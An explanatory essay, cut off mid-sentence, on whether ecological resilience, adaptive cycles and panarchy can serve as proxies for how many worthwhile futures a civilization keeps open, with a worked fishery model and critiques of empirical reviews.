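# Resilience, adaptive capacity and evolvability as models of how many futures a civilization keeps open

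## Civilizational optionality and the argument from ecology

Civilizational optionality is the range of worthwhile futures that a civilization can still reach. Past choices or present circumstances can reduce that range to a single path. Ecologists and evolutionary biologists have long studied the related question of how forests, fish stocks and lineages get through unforeseen events, and some writers now use their answers to judge whole societies. They reason that although nobody can count a society's possible futures, anyone can look at how varied the society is, how much it holds in reserve, and how well it keeps trouble in one part from spreading to the rest.

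Suppose two neighbours earn the same salary. One has savings and a trade that many employers want, while the other has a mortgage that depends on that salary and a skill that only their current employer uses. In an ordinary month their lives look alike, and the difference shows only when an employer closes or one of them wants to do something else.

One historical example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, which began under "interim agreements". Talks on definitive agreements opened five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes this history and writes that the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States. The members therefore had a working project for nine years before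 they settled permanently how to run it. A permanent charter at the start might have produced the same satellites but left the members fewer options for running the project later.

Indy Johar, an architect and co-founder of the design group Dark Matter Labs, argues that a civilization could survive with its institutions, technologies, elites and archives intact and still lose almost every alternative path of development. The argument appears in a 2026 essay for Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking.

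A stable system can also be losing options. Fishermen on Lake Michigan took around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches rose for four years, and then the population collapsed, nearing extinction by the 1950s. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, a paper that founded much of this field, the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) thought that decades of harvesting had worn down the stock's ability to absorb a surprise while nothing looked wrong. The surprise was the sea lamprey, a predator new to the lake, but Holling thought that something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not.

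Wealth is closer to optionality because money buys alternatives, but only while the surrounding economy works. Levin, Anderies and colleagues (2021), in *Governance in the Face of Extreme Events*, give the example of an Alaskan region that depends on salmon. The region can save its profits to get through a sudden loss, but the value of those savings depends on national and global economies, which have shocks of their own. A world dictatorship could be lasting, stable and wealthy while keeping very few futures open.

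Without the word "worthwhile" in the definition, a society could raise its score by developing new ways to ruin itself. But somebody then has to decide which futures are worthwhile, and Johar insists that any such decision stay open to revision, above all by the institutions that claim to protect optionality. That requirement is politically sensible, but it makes scores difficult to compare across decades because the criteria may change.

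### Three sources of the idea

Most of the vocabulary comes from ecology. A system is a set of parts that act on one another, such as the fish, plants and water of a lake, or the banks and borrowers of a country. A disturbance is an event that pushes the system from outside or within. Feedback occurs when the result of a change dampens it, as when predators starve after eating most of their prey, or amplifies it, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal frightens the next depositor. A regime is the pattern of behaviour a system tends to return to after small disturbances. A threshold is the point beyond which the system moves to another regime.

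Holling's examples illustrate the last two terms. A small crater lake in Italy stayed in the same unproductive regime from the end of the last glacial period to Roman times, while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built the Via Cassia, which subtly altered the flow of water, and the lake quickly moved toward a nutrient-rich condition. Some dry cattle ranges in the western United States crossed a similar threshold when grazing and fire prevention let shrubs and trees in. A 17-year grazing experiment indicated that once the trees were big and dense enough to use up the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back. The trees' use of the water was the feedback that kept the new regime in place.

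Holling advises keeping options open at the end of his paper, where he compares two ways of managing natural resources. One aims at a steady yield with as little fluctuation as possible. The other starts from resilience, by which he means the amount of disturbance a system can absorb without leaving its regime. This second approach would stress "the need to keep options open", along with a regional view and variety. He argued that because managers are ignorant of what is coming, they should assume it will be unexpected and build systems that can absorb it in whatever form it arrives. He was writing for people who manage fish, forests and water, and did not extend the argument to civilizations.

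Johar describes optionality as the "maneuver space" a civilization keeps for responding to dangers it cannot identify. In the talk *Civilizational Optioneering*, Johar (2026) proposed that a civilization's longevity depends more on this space than on stability or efficiency. He fears a spiral in which climate and food shocks deepen inequality, inequality leads to conflict, and each crisis leaves less room to respond to the next. He wants investors to rank capital by its "optionality delta", the extent to which an investment widens future possibilities, but he gives no unit for it or method of calculating it.

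Two of his arguments are weaker than the central idea. He argues that losing possible futures is close to an infinite loss because they cannot be listed, but being unable to count something is no evidence that it is infinitely large or valuable. He also contrasts optionality with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, because he thinks longtermists care mainly about civilization's continuity. But MacAskill is among the best-known longtermists, and his essay is about how to improve the future assuming humanity survives.

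MacAskill's case concerns particular events that could force civilization onto one trajectory. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, to make possible commitments that bind indefinitely, and he would postpone such commitments while people lack the wisdom to choose well. He makes four proposals:

- Prevent autocracy after AGI, both inside democracies and between states.
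- Delay large-scale claims on resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, so the first country to seize it could outgrow all others without a fight.
- Write expiry dates into major new laws and institutions. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every law naturally lapses after 19 years.
- Slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up the making of better AI systems, so that people and institutions have time to react.

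He keeps all this separate from steering, which means improving the path civilization takes if it is going to be pushed onto one anyway. He also warns that some of his ideas may prove useless or harmful. The proposals can also conflict. For example, one way to slow the intelligence explosion is to let a single country or project get far enough ahead to pause without being overtaken, but a lead of that size is itself a route to autocracy.

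### Why anyone would want a proxy

MacAskill's method works for dangers that somebody has thought of. For other dangers, people need a proxy, which is something they can measure in place of something they can't measure directly.

The most radical argument comes from theoretical biology. *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* (Felin, Kauffman and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a screwdriver. It can drive screws, wedge a door or open a paint tin. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for a share of the catch. The list of uses has no end and no natural order, because each new use depends on other objects and purposes that may not exist yet. Felin and colleagues think nobody can map a firm's possible strategies either, whereas economists often picture the firm as searching a landscape of strategies that is merely too large to explore in full. Kauffman's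 *Emergence Is Not Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about evolution. Nobody could have deduced from a lungfish's lungs that they would become a swim bladder, the organ that lets a fish sense its buoyancy. He concludes that without a list of possible outcomes, we cannot assign probabilities to them.

This strong conclusion rests largely on well-chosen examples. Even if it holds, some comparisons are still possible. Nobody can list everything a household could do with a screwdriver, or with a full toolbox that includes the screwdriver, but the toolbox allows at least as much. One civilization's options, however, seldom include all of another's. Most large choices create some options and remove others, so judging them requires some way to weigh the options gained against those lost.

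A more practical obstacle is that measuring how much disturbance a system can take requires knowing where its thresholds are. Carpenter, Westley and Turner (2005) point out in *Surrogates for resilience of social-ecological systems* that finding a threshold usually means crossing it. They use the word "surrogate" to acknowledge that the measure is an inference. That is tolerable for a lake, because a manager can compare it with other lakes or study its past, but there is no second civilization on which to test for thresholds.

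Proxies are also risky because planners focus on the parts of a problem they can compute and stop asking about the parts they cannot, as Carpenter, Folke and colleagues (2009) observe in *Resilience*. They recommend a wide range of perspectives and several competing models, which a single index does not provide.

### The argument in six premises

The argument from ecology to civilizations runs as follows.

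1. **Nobody can count open futures, so structure must stand in for them.** "Must" claims a good deal. Naming particular irreversible events and postponing them, as MacAskill does for Forethought, is another response to the same ignorance, and it needs no index.

2. **Ecosystems and lineages that cope with unforeseen change tend to be diverse, redundant and modular.** They contain unlike parts, have more components or capacity than normal times require, and consist of clusters with few links between them. Levin and colleagues name all three among the characteristics behind general resilience, the capacity to withstand a wide range of threats, including unknown ones. They also name open exchange and reserves. A 2012 paper reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change* gives nine enabling conditions, among them leadership and trust. Diversity, redundancy and modularity are therefore a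 selection from a longer list, and a selection that favours what is easy to count.

3. **Coping with change amounts to keeping options open.** Holling borrowed an image of evolution as a game in which the only payoff is to stay in the game. He thought that players stay in by remaining flexible, which supports the premise. But the payoff is persistence, and a lineage could persist for a very long time without ever becoming anything else.

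4. **People can measure these features in economies and governments.** The result may depend on where the measurer stands. In the Alaskan case, fishermen who catch a mixture of stocks are well diversified, while the region as a whole is dangerously dependent on salmon.

5. **The features do the same work there.** Levin and colleagues find the comparison with evolution instructive but limited. Evolution mostly reacts, and at the level of whole ecosystems it often works by eliminating the arrangements that fail. People can plan ahead, and they have good reason to refuse a method of adaptation that runs on elimination.

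6. **They still do it against the disturbances that advanced AI brings.** The ecological evidence concerns fires, droughts, pests and fishing fleets. What MacAskill fears most is a commitment that takes hold and stays, which is hardly a shock to recover from.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. Someone who doubts only the claim about AI could still use the proxy for floods and banking crises. But without the premise that coping keeps options open, the theory explains only how a civilization endures.

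### Three tests for a proxy

The first test of a proxy is whether anyone can compute it from real data. Holling sketched direct measures of resilience but conceded that they require an immense amount of knowledge about a system, more than people will usually have. Johar's optionality delta, as it stands, can't be computed from real data either.

A second test is whether the proxy predicts recovery or innovation in cases that its designers did not use to build it. With enough variables, an analyst can explain every past recovery. New cases are harder to fit by accident, and they matter more here because there is no true count of futures to check the proxy against. *Assessing resilience* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2015) warns that many attempts to measure resilience have little to do with it.

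The third test is whether the proxy tracks available futures and not merely the survival of the present order. After the Great Depression, the United States created federal deposit insurance and Social Security. Levin and colleagues write that these reforms stopped bank runs, kept people out of poverty and settled the system into a new equilibrium. A measure based only on a return to the old arrangements would have counted the reforms as a loss. Levin and colleagues also write that deliberate transformation "involves breaking down the resilience of the old". An entrenched autocracy could recover quickly from every shock and score well on the second test while having hardly any futures open to it. The third test is also the hardest to run, because paths nobody took leave no data. The nearest evidence is whether societies that scored high managed to change course when their people wanted to.

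## Resilience as the disturbance a system can absorb

Holling wrote his 1973 paper partly to distinguish two properties that ecologists had been calling by one name. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts. A system can be very stable but not very resilient, or the reverse.

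### An unstable forest and some steady fisheries

The spruce budworm is a moth whose caterpillars eat conifers. Holling counted six outbreaks in the forests of eastern Canada since the early 1700s, and the insect was exceedingly rare between them. Predators and parasites keep its numbers low until the forest has filled with mature balsam fir and several unusually dry years come in a row. The budworm then multiplies faster than its enemies can and destroys much of the mature fir, and its population collapses once enough trees have died.

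These outbreaks keep the forest mixed. Between outbreaks, fir outcompetes spruce and birch and would eventually exclude them. But the budworm does less harm to spruce and none to birch, so each outbreak restores their share of the forest while a dense crop of young fir grows beneath them. Holling judged the community highly unstable and thought this instability made it enormously resilient.

The Great Lakes fisheries looked much steadier. Before 1930, fleets fished sturgeon in all the lakes, herring in Lake Erie and whitefish in Lake Huron. Each stock gave large catches for a long time and then dropped suddenly, as the Lake Michigan trout did later. Fishing decreased, but the sturgeon, herring and whitefish showed no sign of recovering. This was to be expected for sturgeon, which grow slowly, but slow growth doesn't explain the herring or whitefish. Pollution may have kept the stocks low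 later, but the herring declined in the early 1920s, before pollution was at its worst. Holling inferred that fishing had pushed the herring out of one basin of attraction (all the states from which a system returns to the same regime) and into another with a lower equilibrium.

Perch in Windermere, an English lake, behaved similarly. An experimental fishery began trapping them in 1939 to help salmon and trout, and their numbers fell drastically within three years. Nobody removed perch from the lake's North Basin after 1947, but the population there showed no tendency to recover in the records Holling cites.

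Holling admitted that his sample was biased. Few cases had long records, and some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully. Most of those recoveries happened where animals could move back in from other areas. Similarly, barriers between patches let predator and prey mites persist in a laboratory experiment by Huffaker. A civilization that covers the planet has no outside population to replenish it, so Holling's closed lakes are probably the better comparison.

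Holling later renamed the two properties in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists being moved from equilibrium and how quickly it returns. Ecological resilience is what he had called resilience in 1973. He also described how people tried to stabilize the budworm forest by spraying insecticide over eastern Canada in the 1950s and 1960s. The spraying saved the pulp and paper industry in the short term and encouraged it to build more mills, but it left moderate infestations in place and made the foliage more uniform over larger areas. Holling thought this exposed both the forest and the economy to a worse outbreak than any before.

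Holling looked for the same trade-off in animals. Cold-blooded land animals, whose body temperature varies most, can survive a range of internal temperatures spanning about 40 degrees centigrade. The range is about 30 degrees for cold-blooded animals in water and about 20 for warm-blooded animals, which use ten times as much metabolic energy to keep their temperature steady. He concluded that reducing variability "inevitably" reduces resilience in whatever part of the system is regulated. A comparison of three broad groups of animals is weak evidence that the loss is inevitable. Birds and mammals also flourish, as he acknowledged. A mammal tolerates little change in its internal temperature, but it can stay active on a night too cold for a lizard.

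### A model with two regimes

A short equation shows how steady catches can hide a shrinking margin. Let *x* be the condition of a fish stock, measured from a middling level so that it can be negative. Let *h* be outside pressure, which heavier fishing makes more negative. The stock changes at the rate

dx/dt = h + x − x³

The equation does not describe a real fishery, and its units are arbitrary. When *h* = 0, the rate of change is zero at *x* = −1, 0 and 1. At *x* = 0.5 the rate is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so the stock grows toward 1. At *x* = −0.5 the rate is −0.375, so the stock shrinks toward −1. The stock therefore has a plentiful regime at 1 and a depleted regime at −1, with a threshold at 0.

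Now suppose that fishing intensifies until *h* = −0.3.

| Quantity | *h* = 0 | *h* = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful regime | 1 | 0.79 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.34 |
| Margin (regime minus threshold) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Barrier | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Return rate | 2 | 0.86 |

The margin is the largest sudden loss from which the stock can recover. The barrier can be pictured using a ball rolling on a curve of height V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx. The regime is the bottom of a valley, the threshold is the top of the hill beside it, and the barrier is the difference in height. The barrier matters most when many small random shocks hit the stock. The average wait before they carry the stock over the hill grows roughly exponentially with the barrier, so a barrier one tenth as high can shorten the wait far more than tenfold. The return rate is the speed at which small deviations from the regime die away, and it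 equals 3x² − 1 at the regime. These deviations halve in about 0.35 units of time at first and in about 0.81 under the heavier fishing.

The stock itself has fallen by only a fifth, so a manager who watches its size would miss that nine tenths of the barrier has gone. Suppose a disease then removes 0.6. Under light fishing, the stock drops from 1 to 0.4, stays above the threshold and recovers. Under heavy fishing, it drops from 0.79 to 0.19, below the threshold, and slides to a depleted regime near −1.13. Restoring *h* to 0 then raises the stock only to −1, because the depleted regime persists until *h* rises above about 0.385. Erie's herring likewise stayed scarce after fishing eased. If *h* instead falls to about −0.385, the plentiful regime and its threshold meet and vanish, and beyond that point the stock collapses without any shock.

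Holling proposed two measures of resilience: the area of the basin, and the height of the lowest point on its rim above the equilibrium. The barrier is that height. The plentiful basin extends upward from the threshold without limit, so the margin is the closest measure here to its area. Holling would have counted the return rate among the measures of stability, which he based on the slopes near the equilibrium.

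All three numbers fall together in this equation, which is why researchers treat slow recovery as a warning sign, even in the records of past societies. But the numbers don't have to change together. If everything in the fishery happened ten times as fast, the stock would recover ten times as fast and the threshold would stay the same.

### Four components, and the people who can change them

Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, divide resilience into four components:

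- **Latitude** is the most a system can change before it loses the ability to recover. It corresponds to the width of the basin.
- **Resistance** is how hard the system is to change. A basin with steep sides has more of it.
- **Precariousness** is how close the system is to a threshold now.
- **Panarchy**, or cross-scale effects, covers the influence of larger and smaller systems. Their examples include oppressive politics, invasions, market shifts and climate change, any of which can set off a local change of regime.

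Cross-scale effects enter the fishery equation through *h*. When *h* = 0, a stock at *x* = 0.2 is in the plentiful basin. If demand in a distant city drives *h* down to −0.3, the threshold rises from 0 to 0.34, and the stock, still at *x* = 0.2, is now in the depleted basin. Walker and colleagues describe this happening to lakes. As fertilizer and manure build up in the surrounding soils, the basin for clear water shrinks until it nearly disappears, and the basin for murky water widens.

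One component can make up for another. A warm-blooded body runs very close to its lethal temperature, so it is precarious, but natural selection has given it strong resistance. Walker and colleagues note that managed fisheries and nearly all farmland have not gone through such selection, and they expect these systems to cross thresholds more often. People can raise resistance in ways that reduce latitude. In *Resilience Management in Social-ecological Systems*, Walker, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) compare raising resistance to deepening a cup and increasing latitude to widening it. They warn that policies that make a system more rigid have often reduced its resilience. Researchers call the extreme case a rigidity trap.

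In the 2004 paper, adaptability is the capacity of the people in a system to influence its resilience, which they can do through any of the four components. Managers of a murky lake could chemically bind the phosphate in the water, which moves the lake toward the clear basin, or they could persuade farmers to reduce the phosphorus in the soil, which shrinks the murky basin. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of adaptive capacity, because it covers only people's ability to manage resilience.

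Transformability is the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when conditions make the existing one untenable. After decades of cattle ranching in southeastern Zimbabwe, the land had deteriorated for livestock and the terms of trade had worsened. Following a severe drought in the early 1980s, many separate ranches became a few wildlife conservancies, whose owners removed the cattle and fences and managed the land together for tourism and hunting. No value of *h* can represent this change, because tourism was a new variable that the old landscape of basins did not include. Walker and colleagues also list Zimbabwe among the places where an autocratic regime at a higher level pulled a transformed region back, so creating a new system locally evidently did not guarantee that it would last.

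### Resilience of what, to what

Carpenter, Walker and colleagues argued in *From Metaphor to Measurement* (2001) that measuring resilience requires first specifying which configuration of the system and which disturbances are being considered. They also asked for a time scale.

On sheep farms in western New South Wales, heavy grazing and the end of Aboriginal burning let shrubs replace grass. Past a certain density of shrubs, too little grass remains to carry a fire, so the shrubs stay until they start to die of old age. For wool production this is a collapse. But goats eat some of the shrubs, and in the decade before the paper appeared, goats went from being almost worthless to being worth more than sheep. Shrubland that ruined a wool business could therefore support a goat business, so whether the land has collapsed depends on whether the assessment is of wool production or of grazing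 in general.

The law also limited what the farmers could do next. Their leases granted only grazing rights, so they needed licences to grow crops or sell timber. This mattered little while wool prices were high. When prices fell, the restrictions made it expensive to change occupation, and many farmers left. They had few options even in the good years, but measuring the wool industry's resilience then would not have revealed this.

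Whether a system is resilient can also depend on the period and area considered. Iron axes helped early farming societies clear forest and grow more food, until so little forest remained that leaving fields fallow could no longer restore the soil. Those societies had gained resilience in one period by reducing it in the next. Similarly, a region can survive drought with relief from the state, but if enough regions do this, the state itself may become less resilient.

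Someone also has to decide where a system ends. Limn's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces the habit of treating nature as a set of abstract systems to cybernetics in the 1940s and systems analysis in the 1960s, and argues that Holling's concept depends on this habit. It is fairly harmless for a lake, because the shore provides a boundary. A civilization's boundary is much more a matter of choice, and that choice can determine in advance how resilient the civilization appears.

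### One wide basin or several narrow ones

The argument from ecology depends on the assumption that coping with change amounts to keeping options open. A comparison of two hypothetical societies, with shocks measured on a common scale, tests this assumption. The first society has a single regime and returns to it after any shock smaller than 10. The second can reach five regimes, all of which its people would consider good, but a shock of 3 is enough to push it from one to another. After a shock of 5, the first society has the same economy and constitution as before, whereas the second may have changed from a centralized state to a federation.

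By Holling's definition, the first is more than three times as resilient, but it has only one regime ahead of it, while the second has five. If each regime holds a similar range of worthwhile futures, the second has more optionality, and ranking the two by resilience puts them in the wrong order.

A wide basin can contain a lot of variety, so a constitutional order that lasts through changes of religion, technology and ruling party may count as one regime and still offer more futures than five narrow ones. The second society's regimes are also options only if its people can move between them on purpose. If shocks alone determine where it goes, its people have little say in which future they get. And if a terrible, permanent sixth regime lies next to the other five, narrow margins mean that a small shock could trap the society there.

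One could keep the assumption by defining the system more broadly. Holling described Wisconsin forests in which fires repeatedly push the trees from one basin to another, and he called the whole sequence highly resilient because it keeps repeating. By the same reasoning, the second society's resilience is the largest shock it can absorb without leaving its whole set of five regimes. Resilience is then much closer to optionality. But to draw that boundary, somebody must already know which regimes are within reach and which are good, and the purpose of a proxy was to avoid having to work that out.

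In a related reply, Folke, Carpenter and colleagues argue in *Resilience Thinking* (2010) that transformation at small scales can sustain resilience at larger ones. On this view the thought experiment exaggerates the conflict, since a country may last because its towns and industries keep transforming. Similarly, Walker and colleagues wrote in 2004 that, other things being equal, a system that loses resilience in small, manageable places will be more resilient than one that loses it across whole landscapes. The budworm forest also fits this view, since its stands of trees die and regrow while the forest persists.

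But local change can also weaken the larger system. Townend, French and Nicholls (2024), in *Framing resilience to manage complex environmental systems*, describe a village beside a natural beach. Building a sea defence makes the village much safer at first, but the defence hampers the beach's recovery after storms. If the beach keeps getting lower, the defence eventually fails, leaving the village and beach together less resilient than before.

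The reply also treats the larger system's survival as the goal. A dictatorship might let its provinces experiment with farming and trade, and last longer because of it. Small-scale change would then sustain large-scale resilience, as Folke and colleagues describe, while the country's political options stayed closed. Their work shows only that resilience at one scale is compatible with change at another. The argument from ecology also depends on transformability at the largest scale, which no measure of how well the present regime absorbs shocks includes.

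### Measuring resilience and paying for it

Researchers could calculate the size of the basin by fitting a model like the fishery equation to real data, but the data are seldom good enough. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggested tracking a slow variable that controls the basin. For lakes in the American Midwest, that variable is phosphorus in the soil, which farm agencies often already measure. More soil phosphorus makes the clear-water basin smaller and large pulses of pollution more likely.

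According to a chapter in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, resilience is usually calculated as the distance between the slow variable's current value and its critical value. In the fishery equation, that distance shrinks from 0.385 to 0.085. It is easy to calculate there because the equation gives the critical value, which researchers in the field often do not know.

More than two decades after Carpenter and colleagues, Townend and colleagues still found only limited attempts to quantify resilience for whole systems in environmental policy. Ecologists who quantify it often use an assumed proxy, such as diversity, that may miss essential parts of how the system behaves. Townend and colleagues think no single measure exists. They describe an index for the English coast that combines many indicators of flooding and erosion risk into a score from 0 to 100 percent. The weights reflect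 what local people and officials value, so putting the economy first produces a different map from putting the environment first.

They regard this as a strength because it brings disagreements about values into the open, and for planning a coast they are probably right. But such an index has a serious weakness as a proxy for optionality, because it doesn't locate a threshold and a change in the weights can raise a town's score even if nothing in the town has changed.

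Estimates of cost are even scarcer. Walker and colleagues wrote in 2002 that building resilience "will come at a cost" and compared it to holding part of an investment portfolio for flexibility instead of income, but they gave no figures. One comparison of costs and benefits comes from the Australian rangelands, where a farmer who burns to control shrubs must graze fewer sheep while enough grass builds up to burn. Carpenter and colleagues cite a model in which, unless the shrubs severely reduce grass growth, the wool forgone is worth more than the wool gained by controlling them, so letting them take over is more profitable.

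The sacrifices that resilience requires are harder to accept because its benefits are greatest during occasional upheavals. Walker and colleagues reviewed 150 years of history in the Goulburn-Broken Valley, a farming region in southeastern Australia, and found four periods of major upheaval that lasted 20 to 25 years in total. People there would have made these sacrifices every year, though they needed resilience most in about one year out of seven.

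## The adaptive cycle and panarchy

The Goulburn-Broken Valley had long quiet periods between short upheavals. Holling thought many systems change this way, and in 1986 he proposed a general sequence, the adaptive cycle, with four phases: growth, conservation, release and reorganization. A panarchy is a nested set of adaptive cycles that run at different scales and speeds and affect one another.

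### Four phases in a forest and in an agency

After a fire, a forest starts again on open ground. Grasses, shrubs and fast-growing trees spread from scattered seeds, and few of them depend on one another yet. Over the following decades, slower-growing trees shade them out and the forest enters the conservation phase. It stores more carbon and nutrients every year, most of them in the wood of a few dominant species. Release comes suddenly, when fire, insects or drought kill the old trees and free what they had stored, as in the budworm outbreaks in eastern Canada. During reorganization, buried seeds sprout, soil microbes retain some of the nutrients, and rain washes others away. The same forest may grow back, but if the soil loses too many nutrients or different plants arrive first, the land may become something else, such as grassland.

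An institution can go through the same phases. Suppose a government founds an agency to build dams. In its early years the agency has a few engineers, loose rules and a choice of rivers. As the dams go up, farms and towns come to depend on the water, unions negotiate job protections, and legislators defend the projects in their districts. The agency is now rich and skilled but hard to redirect. Then a dam fails, or a court stops construction. Staff leave and contracts lapse, and for a few years the remaining engineers, land and legal powers are available for other uses. The agency might become an electricity company, a body that restores rivers, or a more modest version of itself.

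The cycle has a front loop of growth and conservation, which is supposed to be slow, and a back loop of release and reorganization, which is supposed to be fast. Real systems can skip phases or go backwards. For example, a young forest can burn before it matures, and an old one can lose a few trees and return to growth.

In *Understanding the Complexity of Economic, Ecological, and Social Systems* (2001), Holling used potential, connectedness and resilience to tell the phases apart. Potential is the stock of resources a system has built up, such as the nutrients in a forest or the skills in an economy. Connectedness is how tightly the parts of the system control one another. Resilience has Holling's usual meaning, and in this scheme it rises and falls over the cycle.

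| Phase | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Low | Low | High |
| Conservation | High | High | Low |
| Release | Low | High | Low |
| Reorganization | High | Low | High |

### Potential as a number of options

Holling wrote that potential "determines the number of alternative options for the future" (quoted in Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues, *Modeling social resilience*, 2023). If he is right, one could estimate a civilization's options from its potential, meaning its accumulated wealth, knowledge and natural resources.

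A system can hold resources it cannot redirect. For example, the young dam agency might have a budget of 10 million, with only 4 million committed. Thirty years later it has 100 million, but contracts, pensions and maintenance take up 97 million. Its potential has grown tenfold, but the amount it could spend on something new has halved, from 6 million to 3 million. If a court then halts construction and the budget shrinks to 60 million, of which 40 million is free, the agency has more options it can use despite having less potential.

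Schweitzer and colleagues quote another account of the cycle, in which a highly connected ecosystem "has fewer options for responding to disturbances". That account ties options to loose connections, whereas Holling ties them to accumulated resources. The two are compatible if potential sets an upper limit on a system's options and connectedness affects how many of them it can use. Holling's statement that potential "sets limits to what is possible" suggests an upper limit. If so, potential alone is a poor proxy for usable options in the conservation phase, when a system is richest and its resources are most tied up.

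Both properties are favourable during reorganization, when potential is high and connectedness is low. Holling (2004), in *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds*, called the back loop a critical time that presents critical opportunities. This doesn't mean a society should welcome a collapse, because the freed resources can drain away, as nutrients do from burned soil. Whoever is best organized at the time may also use the reorganization to close off everyone else's options, as in a coup.

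### Revolt and remember

Holling described two links between the levels of a panarchy. In the first, called revolt, a collapse at a small, fast level spreads to larger, slower ones. For example, a ground fire can climb into the crown of one tree, then burn the surrounding stand and finally the whole forest. In the second, called remember, a larger, slower level supplies material for renewal to a smaller, faster one. After a fire, seeds stored in the soil and trees that survived nearby restock the burned patch.

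Revolts spread more easily when the small cycles are synchronized. Suppose each of three neighbouring forest stands is old enough to carry a crown fire for 20 years in every century. If their ages are independent, all three are old enough at once for 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time, or less than one year in a century. If the stands are all the same age, they are old enough together for 20 years. Each stand is as flammable as before, but a large fire has 25 times as many years in which to start.

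Rules form similar layers. A town may change its bylaws every few years, while national laws last for decades and constitutions for generations. A protest against one local rule can grow until legislators change a national law, which is an example of "revolt". When a cabinet falls, politicians can form another under the constitution's procedures, which is an example of "remember". Holling treated elections as small cycles of renewal. Voters can dismiss a government on a schedule, before discontent grows enough to bring down the state. Forests can't schedule their fires this way, and Holling counted foresight among the differences between human systems and ecosystems.

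On this view, much of what a system can become after a collapse depends on resources outside the part that collapsed, so an inventory of that part alone would miss them. But resources from a larger level also favour a return to the past. A seed bank full of spruce tends to produce a spruce forest, and a constitution that helps a country replace its government quickly also makes the new government more likely to resemble the old one. The "remember" connection is therefore better evidence that a system will persist than that it has many futures.

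### Two traps

If each of the three properties can be high or low, there are eight combinations. The adaptive cycle uses four of them. Two of the others are the poverty trap, where all three properties are low, and the rigidity trap, where all three are high.

In a poverty trap, a system has too few resources to build up more. Farmers who sell their tools to get through a drought have a worse harvest the next year and must sell something else. Their potential is low, so they have few options, as Holling's statement implies. Calling their resilience low is confusing, though, because a condition that people can't escape is very resilient in Holling's original sense. The label makes sense only if it refers to the farmers' livelihoods, not their poverty.

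The rigidity trap is a bigger problem for the argument from ecology. A system in this trap is wealthy and tightly controlled. It absorbs shocks well, but almost nobody in it can try anything new. This makes it the strongest counterexample within panarchy to the premise that coping with change amounts to keeping options open. It also counts against treating potential as a number of options, because a rigidity trap has high potential by definition.

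A defender could reply that such systems only look resilient. *Panarchy* (Rocha, Luvuno and colleagues, 2020), a review of how researchers have used the concept, gives examples of people replacing ecological resilience with expensive artificial controls, such as levees, flood barriers and pesticides. A levee holds back ordinary floods while towns grow behind it, until a larger flood comes over the top. In that case the trap is a long conservation phase that ends in release, and the premise still holds.

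That reply works for levees but less well for a regime with an effective police force and no rivals, which might last for centuries. Whether rigid societies eventually break down is an empirical question, and panarchy scholars have done little research on it. Rocha and colleagues found that researchers studied traps less than the adaptive cycle. They point out that economists have theorized about poverty traps since the 1950s and later tested which kinds of aid help people out of them. They encourage similar work on panarchy.

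### What the reviews found

Three reviews looked at how researchers have used these ideas. *Panarchy*, the 2002 book that Gunderson and Holling edited, had over 7,200 citations when Rocha and colleagues wrote their review. They read and coded a sample of 42 papers, most of them highly cited. They also analyzed the records of 2,177 documents with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together. A topic model can show what researchers write about but not whether their claims are true, so the coded sample is the better evidence here.

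About half of the coded papers were conceptual or used panarchy only as a metaphor. Of the 22 empirical cases, 77 percent used qualitative methods, and most were historical. Only one was at the scale of a nation, and none was larger. Rocha and colleagues concluded that researchers still lack the theory and methods to determine which phase a system is in or how likely it is to enter another. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that anyone who wants to apply panarchy to a civilization has very little earlier work to draw on.

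*The adaptive cycles of woodlands, croplands, rangelands, and fisheries* (2024) reviews 112 studies of natural resources and is more critical. It finds that researchers mostly applied the theory haphazardly, with no procedure to stop them from fitting their data to the path the theory prescribes. They treated the cycle more often as a narrative framework than as a set of testable hypotheses. The review warns that this can lead to bad advice for managers, and it proposes a seven-step procedure for future studies.

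The dam agency illustrates the danger. A historian who already believes in the cycle can call the court ruling a release. If the agency survives the ruling unchanged, the historian can say that it is still in conservation, or that the release happened at a different level. Each reading is plausible, and with all of them available, no outcome would count against the cycle.

The third review covers 14 propositions about resilience that Walker and colleagues published in 2006, hoping that others would test them. In *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later*, MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues (2022) found 627 publications that cited the original paper, 302 of which did not refer to any specific proposition. Researchers had used the proposition about links between levels, including memory and revolt, to support their arguments, but MathisonSlee and colleagues found no real tests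 of it. Only six of the articles focused directly on how these links affect the adaptive cycle.

Another proposition, that a system can reorganize in several different ways after a release, bears even more closely on optionality. None of the citing papers discussed it. They used the cycle to explain the change that had happened, without covering which other changes had been possible. A 2006 study that MathisonSlee and colleagues cite found that resilience did not always decline before a collapse, which conflicts with the standard sequence.

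### Attempts to compute the cycle

*Computing the adaptive cycle* (zu Castell and Schrenk, 2020) proposes a method for calculating all three properties from data, which would leave less room for storytelling. The method needs only a series of measurements for each part of a system, such as yearly counts of each species or a country's yearly exports.

They begin with transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one component, J, improves a forecast of another component, I, beyond what I's own past provides:

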